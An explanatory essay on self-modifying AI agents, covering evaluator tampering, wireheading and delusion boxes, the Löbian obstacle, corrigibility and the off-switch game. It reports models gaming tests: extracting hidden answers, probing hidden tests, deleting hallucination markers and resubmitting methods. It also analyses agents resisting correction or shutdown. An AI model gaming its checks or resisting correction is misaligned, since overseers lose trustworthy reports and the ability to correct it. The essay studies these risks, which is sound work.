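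The model's performance on earlier passages also gradually declined as it took in new ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this, and the reward did not penalise it. A reminder service with the same weakness might slowly lose what it had learned about existing patients' habits as it learned a new patient's.

Most of these systems modify themselves during development, and people would then use the finished agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes how Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, which makes it closer to what engineers call a self-adapting system.

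| System | What changes | What scores a change | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | harness | programming tasks passed | family tree with code, logs and scores |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | harness | tasks passed by an agent and its descendants | family tree with passes and failures |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | harness | tasks passed by an agent and its descendants | family tree, with logs that agents compare before a change |
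| Hyperagents | harness, and the procedure for improving it | performance on the chosen tasks | archive of agents |
| SEAL | weights | performance after training on a self-edit | the new weights, in which the effects of all edits are mixed |

### Luck and selection

When scores rise across successive versions of a self-modifying agent, the rise may be partly luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what would happen if a system tried 99 changes that made no difference and its scores varied only by chance. If the system accepted every change that beat the best score so far, it would accept 4.2 useless changes on average, and its score would appear to rise by 2.51 standard deviations.

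On a test of 60 tasks with a true pass rate of 50%, one standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, so the imaginary gain would be about 16 points. This assumes independent chance errors, but agents that attempt the same tasks tend to share some errors, which would usually make the gain smaller.

The Darwin machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench. The agent that evolved there also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent, and luck can't easily explain that gain because the Polyglot tasks played no part in selecting the agent. The system's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the tasks the system used to choose it and 30.7% on the full set, and luck may be part of the reason for that difference.

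Researchers often leave out the checks that would settle such questions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that improvements help the system make further improvements. Only 60% reported results on tasks that weren't used for selection, and only 22% reran the whole process at least twice and tested the results. Most of these figures come from an AI-assisted reading of the studies, which proved fairly error-prone. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the shares were 45% and 14%.

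Even a real improvement can have an unclear cause, because the agent and its method of improving itself change together. Suppose agents A and B both score zero, but any method would add 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If a system uses its early method on A and its later method on B, the later one will look better by 0.7 even though the two are equally good. Testing both methods on the same starting agent with the same budget avoids this problem. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, four did this.

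One experiment compared the Darwin machine with a version in which the first agent wrote all the changes. The comparison doesn't meet that standard, because the two runs soon had different agents to modify. It shows only that letting the method change was worthwhile over a whole run.

New tasks don't help if the judge that marks them has the same faults as the judge that guided the changes. If the first judge comes to overrate the system by ten points and the second shares half of that bias, the second will overstate the gain by five points. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share of correct answers stayed the same. They also cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task it was supposed to learn.

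### Effects outside the test

A change that really raises a score may still do harm elsewhere. In *RSI-Env* (2026), which tests agents' ability to improve themselves, a run aimed at improving a system's knowledge raised its score on factual questions from 82.0% to 88.0%. But its score on a set of difficult science questions fell to 53.0%, while a run aimed at reasoning reached 69.2% on the same set. A user who needed both abilities might have been better off with the original system.

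Safety can decline in the same way. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-modification "misevolution" when it leads to unintended and possibly harmful results. They found it even in agents built on leading models. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of past work, and others introduced security weaknesses when they created or reused tools.

Ordinary experience could cause this. In an invented case, the reminder service keeps notes on which replies patients rated highly. Patients who asked to skip a dose gave high ratings when it agreed, so the notes fill up with examples of agreeing. Each note is accurate, and the service has correctly learned that agreeing earns high ratings, but it now agrees when patients ask to skip doses that matter.

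Selecting agents by a grade can also have good effects that the grade doesn't measure. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured how often a line of agents, which a system had selected by a numerical grade, cheated on a different kind of task, writing faster code for graphics processors. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% for the 47th and 32% for the 85th. A human-designed agent also cheated 39% of the time. The results don't show which rewrites caused the decline, so nobody could deliberately preserve it, and the next rewrite might undo it without affecting the grade.

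### Three scores for one model

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found a gap between score and value when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer, and in others it used its trial submissions to reveal hidden tests.

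| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as robust. The highest is at least 23 times the lowest, although all three are for the same model on the same tasks. An automatic marker that checked only the final answer would count the cheating as success. A self-modifying agent with such a marker would keep any change that made it better at finding hidden answers. METR avoided that mistake by examining how the model reached its answers and deciding which methods were legitimate.

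METR's tasks have right answers, but in research, people may have to judge whether a result is worth anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

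The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts dozens of times, and these reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

So a system can have a fairly accurate evaluator and still fail to find the change that would improve its evaluation. When a reviewer complains that the data are too thin, the agent learns what is wrong with the result but still has to work out which experiment to run instead. In the reminder service, this would be like getting the patient's honest opinion and not knowing which switch to change.

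Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers might have been harsh because they knew AI had written the work or because they had their own approaches to the same questions. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and nearly all the same failings appeared.

### Ten problems with good tests

Agents did far better on problems that people had already turned into tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller language models. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and revealing private information. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them and sharing the results.

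The scoring made shortcuts difficult. Each behaviour had three to five tests from different sources, and the agents never received the test questions. On each test, there was a gap between the original model's result and a perfect result, and a method's score was the share of that gap it closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

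The same rule would have given the reminder service a low score for repeating its reminders. Raising acknowledgements from 70 to 90 per 100 closes 20/30 of the gap to 100, or 67%. Raising doses taken from 65 to 66 closes 1/35, or 3%. The ordinary average of the two is 35%, but the geometric mean is √(0.67 × 0.03), or about 14%. If the service also measured how little the reminders disturbed the patient, which repetition made worse, the score would drop to zero. Someone would still have to add a pill counter to track doses and decide to measure disturbance.

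For all ten behaviours, the best method improved the model's result on a test that the agents never saw. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times the size. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Several different tests of the same behaviour therefore seem to constrain a search much better than one.

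For seven of the behaviours, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents. People had at most eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both points and suggest that people build the tests and refine the methods that agents find.

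The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from the flagged attempts.

In these experiments the agents changed other models, mostly much weaker ones. In one early trial that came closer to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The trial didn't compare the two versions on anything else.

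Such success may not extend to problems without good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much research on making AI safe involves vague tasks whose results are hard for people to check. Agents could therefore produce convincing work with systematic errors that they and their human supervisors miss, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's results don't contradict this, because the three deliberately chose problems whose results people could already measure.

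### Reasons for a change

The automated researchers recorded their reasons more fully than any of the other systems. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and why it might work. The system then locked the paper so the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the result, and a monitor checked the description against the code. Because the explanation was written in advance, a test result could be evidence against it, although a method can still score well when the explanation for it is bad.

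At least one pattern in the record could mislead an agent into concluding that complexity helps. More complex methods scored higher, but they also tended to come later in a run, when the agents had more results to build on. When the researchers compared methods from the same stage of a run, the relation between complexity and score weakened or reversed. The researchers, not the agents, found that the stage of the run was a confounder, like the good and bad weeks in the reminder service's log.

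None of these systems has been shown to model why a change helps users. The Darwin and Huxley machines learn which versions score well and which ones lead to better versions. The Mendel machine and the automated researchers also form explanations, but these concern failed exercises and test results. None of the experiments measured whether a programmer found the software easier to use or whether anyone benefited from talking to the retrained model.

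The language models inside these systems may have useful information about what people want from software, because their training texts include many explanations of it. An agent could use that information when it proposes a change. But the Darwin machine picks parents by their scores and their number of children, so a feature that saved programmers an hour a day without solving any more exercises would not make its agent more likely to be picked.

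## What happens when the system can change the part that judges value?

Researchers chose the test tasks for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its agents could change some of what the tests relied on. In the case study on hallucination, the test checked for special markers in an agent's record of its tool use. One agent raised its score by removing the code that wrote the markers.

The *evaluator* is the part of a system that scores outcomes or proposed changes. It belongs to the system's structure, so a system free to change its structure can change what it scores as good.

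Suppose the reminder service has an evaluator that scores futures from 0 to 10, and the service can rewrite any of its own code. One rewrite would make the evaluator report 10 for everything. The service would then have no reason to send messages, and the patient would miss many doses. The current evaluator gives that future a 2, and gives a 6 to the future in which the service leaves its code alone. The new evaluator would give the future with the rewrite a 10. Whether the service makes the change depends on which evaluator it uses to decide.

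An ordinary error tends to leave evidence. FUSION, for example, relearned its formulas when its predictions stopped matching the measurements. The rewritten evaluator would produce no mismatch, because the service would correctly predict that it will report a 10. The service could therefore make the rewrite without holding any false belief, and the rewrite would remove the standard by which the service could have recognised it as a mistake.

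### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which agents would make such a change. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will use from the next step on. The agent can always keep the one it has. The model defines three kinds of agent by the quantity that each maximises:

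- *Hedonistic*: 𝔼[Σ γᵏ *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ)], assuming that the present policy continues
- *Ignorant*: 𝔼[Σ γᵏ *u*₀(*h*ₖ)], assuming that the present policy continues
- *Realistic*: 𝔼[Σ γᵏ *u*₀(*h*ₖ)], assuming that each later action comes from whatever policy the agent has by then

Here *k* counts steps from now, *h*ₖ is everything that has happened up to step *k*, and γ again sets how much weight the future gets. The agent's present utility function is *u*₀, and it chooses *u*ₖ₊₁ at step *k*. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then. The other two agents use their present utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account that a rewrite will change its later behaviour.

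Utilities in the model run from 0 to 1 per step, so with γ = 0.9 the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the reminder service averages 0.6 per step when it leaves its code alone and 0.2 after the rewrite, both by its present standard, the totals are 6 and 2. The three agents would compare these numbers:

| Agent | Rewrite the evaluator | Leave it alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6 | rewrites it |
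| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 2 | 6 | leaves it alone |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of the result in each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal choice in every situation. An ignorant agent is indifferent between rewrites, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with the best policy by its own measure will adopt only policies that remain optimal under its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. It can still rewrite its code to run faster.

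Proposition 4 of Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The newer theorem is safer to rely on because it allows the agent to break ties in any way, and so covers every optimal policy.

The proof assumes that the agent can foresee how every rewrite will affect its later behaviour. A real system relies on learned estimates of these effects, like FUSION's formulas, and could damage its evaluator with a rewrite it wrongly judged harmless. The theorem also defines success by the original utility function, so its guarantee holds even if that function is a bad one.

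### The delusion box

A system can change the inputs to its utility function without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that gets a reward for winning. A realistic version of this agent would not replace its utility function, but their theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this possibility with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. The box sits between the environment and the agent's senses and runs whatever program the agent gives it. At first it passes every observation through unchanged. In the reminder service, the box might be a few lines of code between the button and the log, and the service could change that code to record a press after every message.

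They consider four idealised agents, which differ in what they maximise:

| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | reward | sets every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | reaching a goal defined by its observations | produces observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | makes its observations predictable |
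| Knowledge-seeking | information about its environment | does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent can choose to use the box without being certain that it exists. If *P* is the probability it assigns to the box existing and *r* is the average reward it expects without using the box, then using the box is worth more than *P* and not using it is worth less than *Pr* + (1 − *P*). The agent therefore uses the box whenever *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), and may use it at lower probabilities. With an average reward of 0.6, this threshold is about 71%.

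The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because a program it wrote itself can teach it little about the rest of the world. But seeking knowledge would be a poor goal for a reminder service, which might learn more from a patient who missed her doses unpredictably than from one who took them on time. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as arguments rather than full proofs, and their agents need unlimited computing power.

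Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes the simpler case of a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its utility is the number in the register, the robot can increase that number without playing. He suggests defining utility by what people want to happen in the world instead. Hibbard's version defines utility over the agent's model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this works only if the model is accurate.

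Language models have done similar things in practice. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that models had edited the tests they had to pass, overwritten scoring code or searched for hidden answers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. These models interfered with the evidence of their success but did not rewrite their trained goals, so their behaviour is closer to using a delusion box than to hedonistic self-modification. This behaviour doesn't show that they have a lasting aim of raising scores.

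### Changes that require a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the model for the Darwin version, starts with axioms describing its hardware, program, utility function and permitted assumptions about the environment. One part of the program carries out the machine's ordinary task while another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite of the code would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. If it finds one, the machine makes that rewrite. It may change any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

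*Model-based Utility Functions* quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that a Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function only if it first proves that the rewrite is useful according to its present utility function. In the reminder example, it would have to prove that 2 is greater than 6. However, Ring and Orseau note that nothing would prevent a Gödel machine from using the delusion box. If its utility is the reward it receives, a proof that the box increases that reward is valid.

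The machine also has trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. Let *T* be the theory in which it proves things, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The successor will also use *T*, and will take an action only after proving that the action is safe. Since it will face situations that the present machine can't foresee, the machine has to approve it without checking each action. It therefore needs to prove, for every action *b*:

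if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe

By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "If *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe" only for actions *b* that *T* can already prove safe. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself, which says "If *T* proves *L*, then *b* is safe."

1. If *T* proved *L*, it could also prove that it had done so, and would therefore prove that *b* is safe. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself.
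2. Now suppose that *T* also proves the line above, that *b* is safe if *T* proves it safe. Together with the first step, this gives "if *T* proves *L*, then *b* is safe".
3. That sentence is *L*, so *T* has proved *L*. By the first step, it also proves that *b* is safe.

This argument holds for any *b*, so a machine with a general proof that *T* is trustworthy could "prove" that any action was safe, including a disastrous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. It means that a machine reasoning in *T* can't establish its successor's reliability in this way, though the successor may still be reliable.

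One partial solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. A machine can approve the successor if its own axioms state that the weaker theory is reliable. But the theory gets weaker with every rewrite, so a machine that starts with ten levels of strength can approve only a limited series of successors. Another approach replaces proofs with probabilities. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and can come to treat its own future probabilities as reliable. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the method is far too slow for practical use.

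The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests avoid the obstacle but give up the guarantee. Recent theoretical work suggests that no automatic check can fully restore that guarantee. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a check that must approve or reject replacing one agent with another. It constructs adversarial candidates, using the fact that a program's behaviour can depend on a description of its own code. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every case of unrestricted self-modification, whether a property such as safety will survive the next change. This doesn't make every self-modifying system unsafe, because a system can still restrict itself to changes it can check, though it will then reject some good ones.

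### A protected evaluator and an open one

Protecting the evaluator from change would prevent the rewrite that reports 10 for everything, but it would also preserve any existing mistake. Suppose the reminder service's evaluator counts acknowledgements, and its developer wants to replace it with one that counts doses taken and penalises annoyance. Under the new evaluator, the service would turn repetition off, and acknowledgements would fall from 90 to 70 per 100 doses. The current evaluator would therefore score the correction as a loss. If the service were a realistic agent, it would judge both changes with its current evaluator, so it would resist the correction as well as the bad rewrite.

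Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They add that a realistic agent that learns values by gradually replacing its utility function will prefer to stop learning, because its future versions would pursue a different goal.

An evaluator that can change has the opposite weakness. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that an agent that chooses its own changes based on limited evidence can mistake luck for improvement. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a change that improves immediate performance can also damage an agent's ability to learn, until people's corrections have little effect.

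*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions. A system judges possible actions by its current goals, including changes to those goals, and a future version with different goals would usually do badly by the current ones. The paper's example is a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to burn books. This stability protects users from tampering and makes the system more predictable, provided the original goal was good.

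He allows for three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the system for replacing it with a particular number. The function might take up so much memory that the system benefits from deleting parts it never expects to use. Or a system might deter an attacker by visibly adopting a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would leave it worse off. Everitt and colleagues add a more important qualification, that an agent preserves its goals only if it foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present utility function.

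### Goals that evolve or grow back

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that permanently fixing part of an advanced system would work. He expects the system's adaptable parts to work around the fixed ones, and he thinks human goals are too ambiguous and changeable to copy once and for all. He would instead give the system *metagoals*, which are goals about how its goals may change. A goal-stability metagoal would draw the system towards a settled set of goals, while a moderated-goal-evolution metagoal would let its goals keep changing at a limited pace.

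One version relies on the *contraction mapping theorem*. Let *F* be the process that revises the system, and let *d* measure the distance between two possible states of the system. If there is a number *c* below 1 such that

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

for all states *x* and *y*, then repeated revision leads to a single state that further revision leaves unchanged. With *c* = 0.5, a system that starts 8 units from that state will be at most 4 units away after one revision, then 2, then 1. Goertzel applies this idea to probabilities of states and describes his proofs as sketches. The theorem shows that the process settles, but whether it settles on anything good for people depends on *F*.

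In his 2026 essay *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel extends the idea to accidental changes. He asks what would happen if somebody deleted the sentence stating a system's goal. A goal that exists only as an instruction in a prompt would disappear. He calls a goal *possessed* if the system's memories, habits and repair processes would rebuild it and restore its control over behaviour.

Goertzel proposes to measure how well the system repairs its goal by damaging a copy in controlled ways and recording how quickly the goal returns. Repair has to keep pace with the combined effects of damage and deliberate changes. For instance, suppose an undamaged system gains 2 units of disruption each round from both sources. If repair then removes half of the total, the disruption left after each round will never exceed 2 units. If repair removes only 1 unit per round, the disruption will grow without limit.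 Goertzel would therefore have the system check how much disruption remains before approving a change, and postpone a large change until it had recovered from the last one.

This would help with gradual drift, and it turns a vague question about lasting values into one that an experiment could answer. Goertzel developed the mathematics with the help of AI agents but had not yet run the experiments. A reader's comment on the essay raises the more basic objection that the measure detects movement away from the present goal but can't distinguish damage from a justified correction. If the reminder service deeply possessed the goal of getting acknowledgements, its self-repair might restore that goal after its developer had fixed the evaluator.

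### The off switch

Others hold that users should keep the power to correct or stop the system. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it allows this. Corrigibility is harder to arrange than it sounds for a system that maximises something. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so.

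In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to solve this by making the robot uncertain about what a person wants, as in their game with paperclips and staples. New information about the person's wishes improves the robot's estimate of them without changing its aim, so the robot doesn't have the realistic agent's reason to stop learning.

In the off-switch game, the robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person. She knows *U*, but the robot doesn't. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

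Δ = 𝔼[*p*(*U*) × *U*] − max(𝔼[*U*], 0)

where *p*(*U*) is the probability that she allows an action worth *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad for her.

The action could be a rewrite of the reminder service's evaluator. Suppose the service estimates a 60% chance that the rewrite is worth 4 to the patient and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. Making the change immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. If the service asks the patient first and she always decides correctly, she blocks the rewrite in the bad case, so the expected value is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which is 2 higher than without asking.

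Asking her helps less if she makes mistakes. Assume for simplicity that she is equally likely to block a good rewrite and to allow a bad one. The service should then ask her as long as she is wrong less than about 45% of the time. But if it were 95% confident that the rewrite was good, it should ask only if she is wrong less than about 6% of the time. A confident system therefore has little reason to defer to a fallible person, and its confidence may be misplaced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring can be wrong too. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

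Designers can't solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible, because that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a system creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the system has more actions to choose from, as a self-adapting system with many possible structures would.

The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. If the robot has other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and decide for itself. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two more reasons why a system might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn the person's actual preferences. The second possibility is realistic because many different preferences can fit the same behaviour.

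Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the system has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The code works on only one version of the user's operating system. The assistant can tell which version that is, but only the user knows which one she has. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

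| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2 | −1 | 5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best strategy is to refuse when she has version 1 and agree when she has version 2, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. In this game, a system that serves the user as well as possible will sometimes act without asking her. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or the system less, can make the system defer less often.

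Some researchers therefore propose building acceptance of correction into the goal itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a goal into a version under which the system accepts updates, provided that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself as an end in itself. Under a further condition, the converted goal can still lead to the same behaviour in the world as the original. This would help developers make a correction they have already decided on, but someone still has to recognise that a correction is needed.

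Garber and colleagues prove that if the system can communicate everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the user without any loss. In the file example, the assistant would only need to tell the user which version the code was for. If a reminder service proposed to rewrite its evaluator, it could show the patient the code, but she would also need to know how the rewrite would affect her doses and her mornings. The service could tell her that only if it had learned how its structure affects her life.

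## What would a representation of goals have to do?

The reminder service would need to store something about what its patient wants from her mornings before it could tell her how a new evaluator would change them. A *representation* of a goal is whatever a system stores and uses to decide which of two results is better. It could be a number, a graph, some sentences or a simulation.

### Five requirements

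The goal has to refer to people's lives rather than to the system's readings, because a system can reach any goal about a reading by interfering with it. For example, the service could edit its log.

The goal has to keep referring to the same thing when the system's model of the world changes. A system that learns will revise its model many times. If the goal is a list of scores for the states in the old model, the new model may contain none of those states.

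A representation of goals has to record uncertainty about what people want. Otherwise, when a patient dismisses a reminder, the service would treat its explanation as certain and have no reason to ask her why.

A representation of goals has to break down in a way that lets the system credit individual parts of its structure. If the service switches on all three of its optional parts and the patient is better off, it has no basis for keeping one part and dropping another unless it can divide the improvement among them.

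Users have to be able to correct the representation. This depends partly on whether the system would resist the correction, as a realistic agent does, and partly on the form of the goal. A patient has to find a mistake before she can object to it, which is hard when the mistake is a weight of 0.3 in a sum of twenty terms.

### Value computed from a world model

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a way to make a goal refer to the world. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its own actions and observations. It then computes utility from the states of that model, including states it can't observe:

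*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

Here *h* is everything the agent has done and observed, *q* is the model it has learned, and *z* is a possible history of the model's hidden states.

Suppose the reminder service has learned a model in which every 100 repeated reminders bring 90 acknowledgements but only 66 doses taken. If a dose taken is worth 1 and a missed dose 0, each reminder has an expected value of 0.66, however many acknowledgements the service records. Forging acknowledgements would not raise that value, because the model covers the effects of the service's own actions and so would not count a forged acknowledgement as evidence that a dose was taken.

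Hibbard works through a small artificial world with three on/off variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the third, hidden variable. It can override both of its sensors, which makes them a simple delusion box. The variables follow a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of breaking it at each step, so the agent has to keep observing to know where in the pattern it is. Overriding its sensors would worsen its guesses about the hidden variable and lower its expected utility, so it doesn't override them.

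In another example, the agent must predict a variable that it can observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. An agent with working sensors is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so its average accuracy is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With its sensors overridden, it would average 0.5.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents. The agents in these examples also leave their sensors alone only because they need fresh observations. In a world without chance events, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything, so it would lose nothing by overriding its sensors.

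The agent starts without a model, so the designer has to write a *specification*, a description that the agent will later match to something in the model it learns. In the three-variable world, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". This works because there is exactly one such variable. With none or two, the agent would have no definite goal. Hibbard's realistic example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, with a name, an address and pictures to identify him. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for the matching exist and does not describe them. Recognising John Smith from a picture is now routine, but it is harder to work out what he would count as being healthy.

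A goal about the world can also refer to the wrong part of it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward signal is part of the state of the world. If the utility function depends on the reward signal as it stands after any tampering, the agent gets the most utility by fixing the signal at its maximum. So defining utility on states isn't enough to stop an agent from deluding itself.

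Errors in the model also become errors in the utility. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recommends that an agent recompute both as it gains experience and computing power. But a better model may have different states, and the specification may then match none of them.

### When the model changes

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used the term *ontological crisis* for the problem that arises when an agent replaces its model of the world but its goal was defined in terms of the old one. An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and things that its model contains. In his example, an agent has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects,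 and its goal then has no definite meaning.

An agent could avoid the crisis by defining its goal only in terms of sensor readings, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. He proposes translating the utility function instead.

Let *O*₀ be the old model and *O*₁ the new one. The translation is a table φ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The utility of a new state *x* is then the average

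*U*₁(*x*) = Σ φ(*y* | *x*) × *U*₀(*y*)

over the old states *y*. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second table, φ⁻¹, that translates from the old model to the new one. A program looks for the pair of tables that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible:

1. It takes a state in the new model and translates it into the old one.
2. It uses the old model to predict what an action would do.
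3. It translates the prediction back and compares it with the new model's own prediction.
4. It does the same in the opposite direction, and also compares the sensor readings that the two models predict.
5. It adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ to reduce the total mismatch, which it measures by KL divergence.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five squares. The program started from random tables ten times and sometimes got stuck in a poor solution, but its best result was sensible:

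| Square in the new model | Corresponding squares in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. Suppose instead that the agent's goal had been to stand on the old third square. The same table would give the new fourth square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. But if the owner wanted the agent there because of a light switch on the wall, the correct square is the one with the switch, and φ contains no information about which square that is. The method compares how the models behave without using the reasons for the goal.

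The same could happen in a reminder service with a pill counter. Its old model has the states "dose taken" and "dose missed". A new model separates a dose that the patient keeps down from one that she vomits. If the readings in these two states are similar, the translation may map both to "dose taken" and give them full value, although the vomited dose does her little good.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, but a self-adapting system may replace those too.

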